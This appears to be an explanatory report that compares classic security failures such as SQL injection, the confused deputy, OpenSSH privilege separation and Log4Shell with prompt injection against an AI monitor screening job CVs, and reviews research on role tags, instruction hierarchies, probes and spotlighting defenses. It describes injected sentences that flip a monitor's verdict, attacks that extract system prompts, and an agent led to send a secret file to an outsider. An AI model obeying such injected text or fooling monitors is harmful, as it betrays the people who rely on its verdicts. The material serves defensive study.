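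Cheng, Liljestrand and colleagues (2019), in *Exploitation Techniques and Defenses for Data-Oriented Attacks*, concluded that defenders had still not adequately addressed data-oriented attacks, and Chong (2025), in *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses*, reached the same conclusion. Chong adds that, even without injected code, these attacks are Turing-complete, meaning they can in principle carry out any computation.

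A closer equivalent to a prepared statement would be to keep the input within its reserved space. Chen and colleagues reviewed several tools that did this for C programs, but in 2005 they often slowed programs down or required programmers to rewrite code. Even one that checked only text could add up to 200% to the running time of programs that handled a lot of text.

A monitor's verdict resembles the "authenticated" variable, because changing that one value is enough to let the wrong thing through. An SSH user should be able to affect the variable only by proving their identity, and programmers can block every other route. But the hospital wants the contents of a CV to affect the monitor's verdict.

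### The three conditions

Separating commands from data worked for databases because SQL has a formal grammar, the command is complete before the data arrives, and the database doesn't need to interpret the data to carry out the command. A monitor's task fully meets only the second condition, that the command is complete before the data arrives.

With a formal grammar, the programmer can specify exactly what counts as a slot, and the server can enforce it. The hospital's policy and the CVs are in ordinary English, which has no such grammar. Su and Wassermann's definition would not cover the sentence telling the software to approve the application, because that sentence is grammatical and doesn't change the structure of the sentences around it. The hospital can restrict the monitor's output to "approve" or "reject", but an attacker can still succeed by getting the monitor to choose the wrong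 one.

Finishing the policy before any CV arrives does not give the hospital a prepared statement. In the monitor's formula, V(p, x) = f(t(p, x)), the template t joins the policy p and the CV x before the model f processes them, just as a vulnerable program computes run(parse(c + x)). Writing the policy first does not help if the monitor has no counterpart to fill(parse(c), x), which parses the command c before adding the data x. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a fix as complete as the one for SQL.

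The biggest difference is that a database can process data without interpreting it. It can compare a PIN with a stored PIN one character at a time, whether the characters spell a number or a command to delete a table. But a monitor has to base its verdict on what the CV means. Schneier regards this dependence on meaning as part of what makes language models useful, since people want the input to change what the model does.

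The hospital can enforce some parts of its policy without a language model. If the application form has a box that accepts only a number for years of experience, an ordinary program can check whether that number is at least five. No sentence in the CV could affect that check, although an applicant could still enter a false number.

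## How did programs that must read hostile input limit the damage?

Many programs have to interpret whatever strangers send them, whereas a database can store a hostile sentence without interpreting it. A login server decodes messages from people who have not yet proved who they are, and an antivirus program opens files that may be malware. Programmers try to remove every bug from such programs but rarely succeed, so they also assume that an attacker will take over the part that reads hostile input, and they give that part as little power as possible. This limits the damage from a takeover but, unlike a separate signaling link or a prepared statement, does not prevent one.

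### Least privilege

Many people often shared one computer in 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. Under the principle of least privilege, every program and every user should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A privilege is permission to do something, such as printing a report or changing a file. The paper's example was the military's "need-to-know" rule, which lets people see secret information only if their work requires it.

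The paper's opening example, an airline reservation system, shows the benefit. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for people whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent can also print a list of everyone booked on that agent's flights. The airline might withhold this power from reservation agents so that the right manager reviews any police request for a passenger list. Someone who tricked a reservation agent could then get a booking canceled but not get the list.

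Least privilege also leaves fewer programs to check when a privilege has been misused. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to refuse access unless a rule permits it, because a mistake in a list of permissions usually locks out someone who should have access, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions can let an intruder in unnoticed. They also wanted protection mechanisms small enough to inspect line by line, because ordinary use does not reveal the mistakes that an attacker would look for. Bell's engineers had this problem when they tuned their tone receivers on ordinary calls.

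### The confused deputy

Least privilege is harder to apply when a program acts for two parties at once. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, and give it the name of a file where it would write debugging information.

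Tymshare wanted statistics on how customers used the programming language, so its staff made the compiler record them in a file called STAT in the compiler's own directory, SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler permission to write to any file in SYSX. The same directory held the company's billing information in a file called BILL. One customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging information. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the billing information.

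The customer supplied a file name where the compiler expected one, and the compiler used it as its programmers intended, so no command was injected. Parameterization would not have helped, because the billing file's name was a valid file name. In Hardy's analysis, the fundamental problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources. It had the customer's permission to write to the customer's files and Tymshare's permission to write in SYSX, and it could not tell the operating system which permission it was using for a particular file.

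The obvious fixes did not work well. The compiler could not refuse all names in other directories, because customers had good reasons to use them. It could not refuse every file in SYSX either, because some people might have legitimate access to that directory. Refusing only BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. The conditions for opening a file contained 14 "and"s and "or"s the last time Hardy wrote them down.

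Hardy preferred capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves whoever presents it may access the object it names. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and each customer would give it another for the debugging file. A customer with no right to change the billing information would have no capability for it to give. Since a capability both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it, a customer could not name a file and rely on the compiler's permission to change it.

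A hospital status page that asks only for an application number has the same weakness, because the program behind it has permission to read every application and uses that permission for anyone who types a number. David C borrowed Hardy's term to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy".

### How OpenSSH split its login server

OpenSSH is software for logging in to a computer remotely. Its server needs the powers of the superuser, the most powerful account on a Unix system, for tasks such as proving the machine's identity with its private key and opening a terminal for each user. It may have to do either again at any time during a connection, so it cannot give up those powers after starting. In older versions, the process with these powers also decoded every message from the network, including messages from people who had not logged in, so one bug in that code could give a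 stranger control of the machine.

In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe dividing this process in two. Their method, privilege separation, gives few powers to the part of a program that reads hostile input. They call the powerful part a "monitor", although it checks short requests rather than judging text. The monitor is the parent process and starts the other part, its child. A login has five steps.

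1. When someone connects, the server starts a parent process with superuser privileges, and the parent starts a child.
2. The child gives up its privileges. It switches to an otherwise unused account and cuts itself off from all files except an empty directory, where it cannot create anything. Unix already stops it from altering the parent's memory.
3. The child handles all communication with the network. When it needs something that requires privileges, it sends the parent a request, with a number that gives the type.
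4. The parent looks up whether it may grant that type of request at that stage of the login. If so, it does the work and returns the result. If not, it shuts down.
5. Once the parent has accepted the user's password or key, the child hands over the state of the connection and exits. The parent then starts a new child with the user's own privileges and no others.

The list of requests is short:

| Stage | What the child may request | What the parent returns |
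|---|---|---|
| Setting up encryption | Numbers for the key exchange, once | Suitable numbers from a file |
| Setting up encryption | Proof of the server's identity, once | A signature, but never the private key |
| Naming the user | A check of the user name | Whether that user may log in |
| Proving the user's identity | A check of a password or key | Success or failure |
| After login | A terminal for the user | An open terminal |

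Suppose an attacker finds a bug in the code that decodes messages and takes over the child before logging in. The attacker can send the parent any request, but has no files to read and cannot interfere with other people's connections. The attacker can have the parent check a password, but anyone who connects to the server can do that. The attacker cannot mark the login as successful, because the parent checks the password itself and records the result. Chen and colleagues attacked an SSH server by overwriting an "authenticated" variable, but overwriting such a variable in the child would not be enough to log in.

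An attacker who hijacks the child can still open network connections from the server, which is dangerous if other machines grant access based on the server's address. The attacker can also learn some facts about the system, such as the time, use up memory or processing power, and send the parent malformed requests in the hope of finding a bug there. The design therefore depends on the code that reads those requests, so Provos and colleagues made its checks strict and recommended auditing it carefully.

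Provos and colleagues estimated the benefit by counting lines of source code. Including the outside libraries that OpenSSH used, 17,589 lines (67.7%) now ran without privileges and 8,391 (32.3%) still ran with them. In OpenSSH's own code, 75% of the lines now ran without privileges. If bugs occur evenly throughout the code, about two thirds of new ones would give an attacker no extra privileges. They acknowledged that this is only a rough estimate. The true benefit may have been larger, because code that decodes complicated messages from strangers probably gives attackers more opportunities per line than other code, and most of it was in the unprivileged child process.

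Their review of five serious flaws in OpenSSH and its libraries is stronger evidence. They concluded that privilege separation would have contained all five, including some that nobody knew about when they wrote the new code. One flaw was in zlib, an outside compression library, so inspecting OpenSSH's own code could not have revealed it.

Provos and colleagues added privilege separation to OpenSSH by changing only about 950 of its 44,000 existing lines and adding about 3,000. The change barely slowed logins, which took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775 with compression on. OpenSSH's documentation now describes privilege separation as mandatory.

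### A worm that infected firewalls

Another of the five flaws was in code for detecting an attack on the SSH protocol. Security software is especially exposed to such flaws because it examines input that other programs would ignore. For example, a computer normally doesn't decode messages for a chat program it does not run, but a tool that inspects all its traffic may.

Firewall products from Internet Security Systems (ISS) contained a module that analyzed the traffic of common applications. One routine treated packets with a certain port number (a label that helps direct traffic to the right program) as coming from servers of the chat service ICQ. The routine had several buffer overflows, so an attacker could send a packet with that number and run code on the machine the product was protecting, even if the machine was not running ICQ.

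ISS and eEye Digital Security, the company that found the flaw, announced it on March 18, 2004, and ISS provided corrected software. The next evening someone released the Witty worm, a program that used the flaw to copy itself between computers. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, tracked it using a large block of internet addresses with almost no real computers behind them. The worm sent copies to random addresses, so the block, which contained about one in 256 of all addresses, received about one in 256 copies.

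The Witty worm reached most of the vulnerable computers within about 45 minutes and infected about 12,000 at most. Each infected computer sent 20,000 packets, overwrote a random part of its own disk, and repeated this until it crashed or someone restarted it. Half of the infected computers were inactive after 12 hours, which Shannon and Moore attributed mainly to the damage the worm had done.

According to Shannon and Moore, the Witty worm was the first widespread worm to attack a security product. All the victims had taken the trouble to run a firewall, and they had only a day to update it. Without the firewall inspecting their traffic, they would have been safe from this worm, though perhaps not from other attacks. Shannon and Moore concluded that security could not depend on users installing each patch in time.

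### An antivirus engine in a sandbox

Antivirus programs have to open many kinds of files, often with more privileges than the programs that normally open them. Microsoft (2017) announced a flaw in the file-scanning engine used by several of its products, including Windows Defender. A specially made file could corrupt the engine's memory during a scan and run the attacker's code with full control of the computer. With real-time protection on, the engine scanned files automatically, so a victim could trigger the attack just by viewing a website that delivered the file.

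Natalie Silvanovich and Tavis Ormandy of Google's Project Zero had reported the flaw privately. According to CERT-EU's *Critical Microsoft Scripting Engine Memory Corruption Vulnerability*, Microsoft issued an emergency update on the day of the announcement and knew of no attacks that had used the flaw. But fixing one bug did not remove the underlying risk. Stevens (2018) explains in *Windows Defender's Sandbox* that the engine needs a lot of code to read many file formats. More code means more potential bugs, and high privileges make each one more dangerous.

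In October 2018, Microsoft announced that Windows Defender could run in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do to the rest of the computer. The engineers split the software into two processes, as in OpenSSH. The sandboxed process does the riskiest work, such as scanning untrusted files and unpacking archives. The other process keeps its high privileges for the work that requires them.

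The sandboxed process inspects data that it requests from the privileged process. Microsoft decided against giving the sandboxed process direct access to files, because that would often have given it significant privileges. Both processes use the same information about known malware, most of it in files they can read but not change. The sandboxed process cannot start scans by itself.

Disinfection was more difficult because the antivirus software has to modify the file on the user's disk to try to restore its pre-infection state. Microsoft kept this task in the privileged process so that an attacker who had taken over the sandbox could not change the file in unexpected ways.

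The sandbox was still optional years later. According to Microsoft's current documentation, administrators can turn it on with a setting, and the privileged process does the scanning when it is off.

### A logging library that ran what it recorded

Programmers may not realize that a program reads hostile input. Log4j, for example, is a free library for recording events in Java programs, and thousands of software packages contain it. The hospital's website might use it to record every surname that does not match an application. Visitors type these surnames, so the log contains untrusted text, but the library should only have to write it down.

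Log4j also searched the text for expressions to replace with other information, a feature called lookups. Slides from a 2025 talk at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, give the example `${sys:user.name}`, which stands for the name of the account running the program. In July 2013, Log4j's volunteer maintainers accepted a new kind of lookup from a community member, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official American inquiry. The new lookup used JNDI, a Java interface that can fetch data and objects from a directory on another computer.

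This led to the Log4Shell flaw. An attacker could type a lookup that pointed to a server they controlled. When the website recorded the text, Log4j carried out the lookup and contacted the server, which could then supply code for the website's computer to run. Goers (2021), in *CVE-2021-44228*, warned that an attacker needed to control only a log message or one of its parameters, the values that a programmer passes separately from the fixed text. Programmers who had kept the two apart were still at risk because the library treated the values as possible commands.

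An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j, on November 24, 2021. On December 9 the engineer warned that people were discussing it publicly, and the foundation released a fix the next day, earlier than planned. US government analysts rated the flaw's severity 10.0, the highest possible score. Five days after the flaw became public, the internet company Cloudflare saw 400 attempts per second to exploit it. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks.

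The Cyber Safety Review Board was somewhat surprised to find less exploitation of the Log4j flaw than many experts had predicted, although there is no authoritative count of such attacks. The board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer, partly because many organizations did not know which of their programs contained it.

The first Log4j fix turned off lookups in messages by default, but it was incomplete for some configurations. Tenable's *CVE-2021-45046* (2021) records that the next version removed them from messages altogether. According to Apache Log4j's *Security*, the library now looks for slots only in the programmer's fixed text, not in the values it inserts. *Security* also tells programmers never to build the fixed text from user input. Prepared statements use the same remedy, which suits a log because recording text does not require interpreting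 it.

An attacker can falsify a log without running any code. If the log records each event as a plain line of text, the attacker can submit a line break followed by text that looks like a separate event. Apache Logging Services describes this as a common way to hide malicious activity. Log4j can prevent it by writing events in a structured format that encodes line breaks, so they cannot start a new entry.

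The software cannot reject all suspicious text, because an attacker could then use such text to disrupt the service, as Apache Logging Services points out. Even a correctly formatted log records only what the visitor typed, so it will contain "Reyes" if someone with a different surname enters that name.

### Two readings of the same traffic

A monitor can return a wrong verdict even if nobody has hijacked it and its code works as intended. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) studied network intrusion detection systems, which inspect copies of network packets for signs of attack. A packet is dangerous only because of what the receiving machine does with it, so the detector has to predict that machine's behavior.

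A network intrusion detector often cannot tell how the machine it protects will read a packet. Some operating systems accept damaged packets that others reject, and a machine that has run out of memory may discard a packet it would normally process. The harm depends on how the machine reads the traffic, so if an attacker can make the detector read it differently, the detector's verdict is about a different message from the one the machine acts on. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular intrusion detection systems then on the market and found all four vulnerable to every attack they tried.

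Their tests are old, but the same problem occurs outside networks. PDO and MySQL found the slots in a query in different places. Hidden text in a CV also produces two readings, because software may read words that a recruiter cannot see.

A detector that inspects packets also needs to know how each machine handles unusual traffic and what state the machine is in. Packets don't contain this, so inspecting them more carefully would not solve the problem. A detector installed on the protected machine can get this information from the operating system, although it may miss low-level events on the network.

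Ptacek and Newsham also point out that such detectors are "fail-open", meaning that traffic keeps flowing uninspected if an attacker crashes one. A good firewall fails closed, so nothing gets through when it crashes. A sandbox can keep a crash from spreading, but the designer still has to decide what happens to the input while there is no verdict.

### Why a confined reader can still give a false report

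Sandboxing the detectors that Ptacek and Newsham tested would not have corrected their verdicts, because a detector needs no special privileges to make a wrong prediction. Similarly, an attacker who took over the sandboxed process in which Windows Defender scans untrusted files could make it report that a malicious file was clean. The privileged process could check the result by scanning the file itself, but that would expose it to the danger that led Microsoft to build the sandbox.

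A second sandboxed scanner with different code might catch a false report from the first. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly recommended requiring two keys for access to protected information, so that no single deception is enough. But two scanners help only if the same file cannot mislead both, and their designers may not be able to establish that in advance.

OpenSSH largely avoids this problem because the parent can check a password against its own records instead of relying on the child's result. The parent can do this without decoding everything else that came from the network. Each child also serves only one connection. Provos and colleagues wrote that, ideally, a bug would result only in "denial of service to the adversary himself".

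An antivirus scanner is different because other people rely on its verdict on the attacker's file. Microsoft planned to replace the sandboxed processes more often and at unpredictable times. This could keep a hijacked scanner from misjudging later files, but it would be too late for the file that hijacked it.

Least privilege cannot remove this risk, because a monitor has to return a verdict, and that verdict can be wrong. Confining the hospital's screening monitor would stop a sentence in a CV from making it delete records or send emails, but the sentence could still get an unqualified applicant an interview.

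## Do role tags separate instructions from data inside a language model?

Confining the hospital's monitor cannot protect its verdict. The verdict is protected only if the model follows instructions from the policy and none from the CV. Developers try to teach models this distinction with role tags, which are markers in the input that label text as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model.

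### How tags get into the input

In 2020, a language model given the question "What is 1+1?" might answer "What is 2+2?", because it had only learned to continue text. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how people got proper answers by typing labels such as "User" and "Assistant", as in a script. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, software inserted these labels as tags that users could not edit. Developers later added a tag for results from tools, such as web pages, and another for the private reasoning that many models write before they answer.

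In the template for Meta's Llama 3 models, each turn starts with a header that gives the name of the role between two special tokens. The text follows the header, and another special token ends the turn. The hospital could put its policy in a system turn and the CV in a user turn. The template would then open an assistant turn, where the model writes its verdict.

An applicant normally can't forge a role tag. If someone types a tag into a chat program, the provider's software can split it into several ordinary tokens, so the model never receives the special one. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026) remarked that role tags "seem like in-band signalling". This is half right, because the tags travel in the same sequence as the CV but the applicant normally can't write them.

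A language model has no equivalent of the byte count that keeps values separate from a PostgreSQL query. In the formula V(p, x) = f(t(p, x)), the template t adds the role tags reliably, but the model f processes them like any other tokens. The tags affect the verdict only through what the model learned in training, which may give them a lot of weight or very little. The model may also rely on other features of the text.

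### Training a model to rank roles

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed giving the developer's system message the highest priority, followed by the user's message and then tool results. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits with the higher-ranked ones. Otherwise the model should ignore it, or refuse if it cannot proceed.

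They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of both cases. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had not seen the lower-ranked instruction.

Screening CVs is what Wallace and colleagues call a closed-domain task, where the developer has fixed the job and nothing in the input counts as a legitimate instruction. To make training examples for these tasks, they had a model process text containing injected instructions, with an extra warning to treat those instructions as data. They discarded the cases where the model followed the injected instructions anyway, then removed the warning from the remaining examples and trained on those. In one example, the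 system message contains an instruction to list the main verbs in a passage, the passage contains an instruction to become a greeting bot, and the correct answer is a list of the passage's verbs.

The training improved the model's defense against attempts to extract its system message by 63%. It also improved resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. But the model ignored or refused some harmless requests.

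Developers have since added levels. OpenAI's programming reference describes developer messages as instructions that the model "should follow, regardless of messages sent by the user". Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, rank system above developer, developer above user, and user above tool, and express the rule mathematically. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions from the role at rank i. Starting at the top, the acceptable responses are

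Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set is not empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The hospital's policy allows only "reject" for the applicant with two years' experience, while the sentence in the CV allows only "approve". No response satisfies both, so the rule drops the CV's instruction and the verdict stays "reject".

But suppose the policy doesn't say whether volunteer work counts as experience, and the CV includes an instruction to count it. Either verdict would comply with the policy, so the rule would let the CV's instruction decide. Ranking instructions still gives the lowest rank some control, but untrusted text should have no control over a monitor. Wallace and colleagues' closed-domain training is closer to what the hospital wants.

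The formula describes the behavior that training rewards; no part of the model calculates these sets when it runs. Guo and colleagues had a second model write conflicting messages aimed at the current version of GPT-5 Mini, used ordinary programs to grade the responses, and rewarded the ones that obeyed the higher-ranked message. Across 16 tests, the share of responses that did so rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. General chat quality dropped slightly in one comparison, where the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

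*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares an instruction hierarchy to the "no write up" rule in computer security, which forbids a lower level from changing a higher one. An operating system can enforce that rule by refusing the change, while training a model can only make violations less common.

The kinds of conflict included in the training also matter. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, found that the existing training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA had no examples of conflict between two goals, as opposed to between a goal and a constraint. Adding such examples made two open models follow the hierarchy better on a wide range of other tasks. This suggests that the models had not already learned a general rule about roles,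 since the new examples should then have helped little. Hijacking seems to be a conflict between goals, because the untrusted text gives the monitor a different task.

### Shortcuts that look like role separation

A model can resist an injected instruction because the instruction's role tag gives it no authority, or because the instruction resembles attacks from training. Most tests cannot distinguish these explanations because they put every attack in the low-ranked role. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) therefore also put the attack in the high-ranked role.

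Researchers fine-tuned a GPT-3.5 model on data built according to Wallace and colleagues' framework. Each test had a system message that told the model when to refuse and a user request that called for refusal. They then added a sentence to either the user's message or the system message, telling the model to ignore its constraints. The original model refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 74% when it was in the system message. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time, respectively. It isn't obvious how a model should handle a system message that contradicts itself, but the nearly equal rates suggest that the training taught the model to respond to the sentence rather than to its source.

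Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 examples that contained no attacks. Each user message could be read as either data or a request. In one example, the system message asks whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user message is "What if humans could live forever?" The correct response is "Hypothetical", not an answer to the question. The researchers then tested the model on attacks collected from online games, which it could not have memorized from this training.

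The model resisted many more attacks than before, partly because it had learned to obey the kinds of task that appeared in system messages during training, wherever they appeared in the input. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its output hardly changed. Adding swapped examples to the training data reduced this reliance on the kind of task.

The new model used a different shortcut, giving special weight to whatever came first. If the system message began with a few general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", the model often failed to apply the important instruction after them. On one test, the first such insertions cut its performance from 100% to below 50%. The same sentences did much less harm when placed after the instruction. Inserting empty tokens had a similar effect, so distance from the start mattered even when the added text meant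 nothing. A monitor with this shortcut might apply a hospital's policy less reliably if its system message opened with a paragraph about the hospital.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the tags were too weak a signal. A tag marks only the boundary between two pieces of text, and models see few such markers in the ordinary text that makes up most of their training data. Fine-tuning the model's representation of the tags made little difference.

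Changing the position numbers worked better. A model receives a number for each token's position in the sequence. If the last system token has position k, the first user token would normally have position k + 1. The researchers gave it position k + 1 + d instead, with d = 512 for Llama, and kept the order within each message. This marked the role of every user token, not just those next to the tag. The table gives the share of attacks that each version of Llama resisted.

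| Test | Before training | Standard training | Stronger tags | Position gap | Swapped examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt extraction, Gandalf Summarization | 10% | 90% | 93% | 85% | 94% |
| Prompt extraction, Gandalf Ignore | 0% | 86% | 89% | 94% | 94% |
| Prompt extraction, TensorTrust | 4% | 33% | 35% | 62% | 96% |
| Hijacking, TensorTrust | 4% | 33% | 32% | 37% | 72% |

The swapped examples helped most on these tests, but the model still relied on the shortcut about the start of the text. Adding the position gap reduced that reliance. Wang and colleagues argue that adding examples to fix one shortcut at a time could go on forever. Their own method, the position gap, was far from a complete fix, though. With standard training data, it raised resistance to hijacking by only four percentage points for Llama, and from 37% to 50% for Google's Gemma 2.

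### Looking for roles inside the model

A model's answers cannot show whether it failed to register a role or registered the role and disregarded it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the difference in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a label from those numbers. For a token with hidden state h, the probe gives role r the probability

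P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ · h + bₛ),

where the sum runs over all the roles s, and training the probe sets the weights w and the constants b.

To train a probe, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and wrapped a copy of each passage in each of five tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The five copies had the same words, so the probe could learn only what the tags did to the hidden states. A probe trained on real conversations could instead learn the style of requests, because text in user tags usually reads like a request.

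The researchers applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes, in which the model gpt-oss-20b had written private reasoning before each answer. With the correct tags, the reasoning text averaged an 85% probability of being reasoning, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the final answers. When the researchers removed all the tags, the reasoning text still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation in user tags, it scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

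The probe never learned to detect writing style, so its scores on untagged text suggest that style and tags produce a similar pattern in the hidden states, and that style has the stronger effect when the two disagree. As with guard action in Bell's telephone receivers, the result depends on features that an outsider can imitate.

This was one conversation, and gpt-oss-20b separates the reasoning role from the others unusually well. But Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern for user text in 200 conversations across four open models. With the correct tags, users' messages scored between 84% and nearly 100% as user text. In tool tags, which should have marked them as data, they still scored between 76% and 88%. The tags had some effect, since changing them lowered the score by 3 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model.

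The system role depended heavily on position. The later text came in the input, the lower it scored as system text, and inserting system tags made no difference. This is consistent with the shortcut Wang and colleagues found and may explain why models follow long system messages less reliably.

Ye and colleagues then tested whether the scores predicted behavior. They asked an agent, a model that can take actions such as running commands, to summarize a web page containing a command to send a secret file to an outsider. They kept the command the same but varied the text around it. In 1,000 trials, the agent sent the file 2% of the time when the command scored lowest as user text and 70% of the time when it scored highest. The relationship also held among variants of the same general type. The researchers calculated the scores before the agent produced output, so the scores could not simply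 reflect its decision to comply. However, changing the surrounding text might also have made the command more persuasive in ways the probe did not measure.

In experiments on four open models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, tags did not reliably control a representation of role that is associated with obedience. A linear probe can't rule out that another part of the hidden state distinguishes a genuine tag from an imitation. Ye and colleagues did not test larger models with these probes, and they measured an agent's actions rather than a monitor's verdicts. They report that leading closed models now mostly resist the specific attack they developed, but they think the models do so by distrusting text that looks like reasoning, including the models' own, rather than by identifying its source.

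### Failing to notice or failing to act

Ye and colleagues conclude that models misperceive roles. Other evidence suggests that a model can detect an injected instruction and follow it anyway. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether the latest tool result contained an injected instruction. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a random example with an injection scores higher than a random one without, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The best probes scored at least 0.93 for all eight open models, including one with 2.8 trillion parameters, when tested on attacks, tasks and agent instructions that were all absent from the probes' training.

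The models did not always act on this information. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) summarizes the study's analysis of 634 turns in which the probe correctly flagged an injection for Qwen3-8B. In 47.0% of them, the model mentioned the risk in its written reasoning, but its next action was not defensive. In another 30.9%, it did not explicitly discuss the risk in its reasoning. When Dong and colleagues inserted a short warning into the reasoning whenever the probe detected an injection, the success rate of a set of difficult benchmark attacks fell from 47.2% to 2.9%. The attacks were not designed to defeat this defense, but the drop suggests that the model had information it was not using.

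*Who is In Charge?* (2025) found a similar mismatch. Its probes detected conflicts between system and user instructions earlier and more strongly than conflicts involving social authority, such as an expert's opinion. Yet in previous research, models obeyed the system over the user less often than they deferred to social authority.

These results do not necessarily contradict the role probes. A hidden state could indicate that a web page contains an instruction and also represent that instruction as if it came from the user. If so, a monitor at the hospital might detect a suspicious sentence in a CV and still return the verdict that sentence specifies.

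Gupta and Tembey tested an adapted role probe on two newer open models, using 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs for each. The probe measured how much the outside text resembled system text. It distinguished successful attacks from harmless inputs with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.80, compared with 0.63 and 0.76 for failed attacks. This fits the theory that role confusion helps attacks succeed, though the difference was small for the second model. They caution that wording, length, source or type of attack might explain the differences. They also put the trusted task and the outside text in the same user message, so their experiment did not test whether outside text could overcome a role tag that correctly separated it from the task.

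### Whether the gap can close

In 2024, Schneier expected defenses to remain piecemeal because people want data to change what a model does. He was describing current models, though, and did not prove that separation is impossible. He ended by predicting that a researcher would "someday" find a way to separate instructions from data.

David C of the NCSC is more pessimistic. He considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it may lead developers to expect an equally complete fix. Programmers could repair a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, but he sees no equivalent repair for an "inherently confusable" model. He accepts that training and tags make attacks harder, but wants organizations to plan for the remaining risk and to avoid using language models where they cannot tolerate it.

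Researchers working on training and architecture think they can reduce the problem. Guo and colleagues made a model follow the hierarchy more often, and *ASIDE* (2025) proposes building the distinction into the model itself. Ye and colleagues also leave this possibility open by asking how design and training could produce clean boundaries between roles. They showed that several existing models do not make the distinction reliably, which is a weaker finding than the one reported in Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), that they confirmed such a distinction is "not possible".

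Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Training reduces how often attacks succeed, which is valuable, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that a prepared statement does. According to Ye and colleagues, a May 2026 study found that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 still failed against automated attacks 11% and 25% of the time, respectively.

An attacker who can keep trying benefits from even a modest failure rate. If each attempt has an independent probability q of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

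1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Guo and colleagues trained a model that people still defeated in about 12% of attempts. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have a 72% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and a nursing applicant may get only one. But applicants can copy a sentence that worked for someone else, and they have many chances to find such a sentence when a monitor reads thousands of CVs.

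## Can a monitor have the equivalent of a parameterized query?

A prepared statement is safe because the database parses the command before it receives any values. A monitor with the same protection would fix what the policy requires before reading the CV, so no sentence in the CV could change the task. Researchers have tried to approximate this by marking the untrusted text, training models on inputs with reserved separators, changing how the network represents data, and removing the written policy from the input. In every case the untrusted text still passes through the network that produces the verdict, so the protection depends on exactly what the designers fixed beforehand.

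### Marking every word as data

A role tag marks only the boundary of a piece of text, so a word in the middle of a long CV carries no sign of where it came from. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tried extending the mark through the whole text. Their method changes the text before the model reads it and explains the change in the system message. It has three forms:

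- Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text.
- Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so "current nursing license" becomes "current^nursing^license".
- Encoding rewrites the text in a code such as base64, which turns any text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A capable model can read base64 directly.

The monitor's verdict becomes V(p, x) = f(t(p, m(x))), where m is the marking and the policy p now also explains the marking.

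The researchers tested this on 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to return a single keyword instead of doing the assigned task. The attack success rate was the share of documents for which the model returned the keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized the documents without any defense, the rate was about 60%. Warning the model not to obey the document hardly helped, while delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding to 0.0%. When the task was to answer questions about the document, the rates were 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

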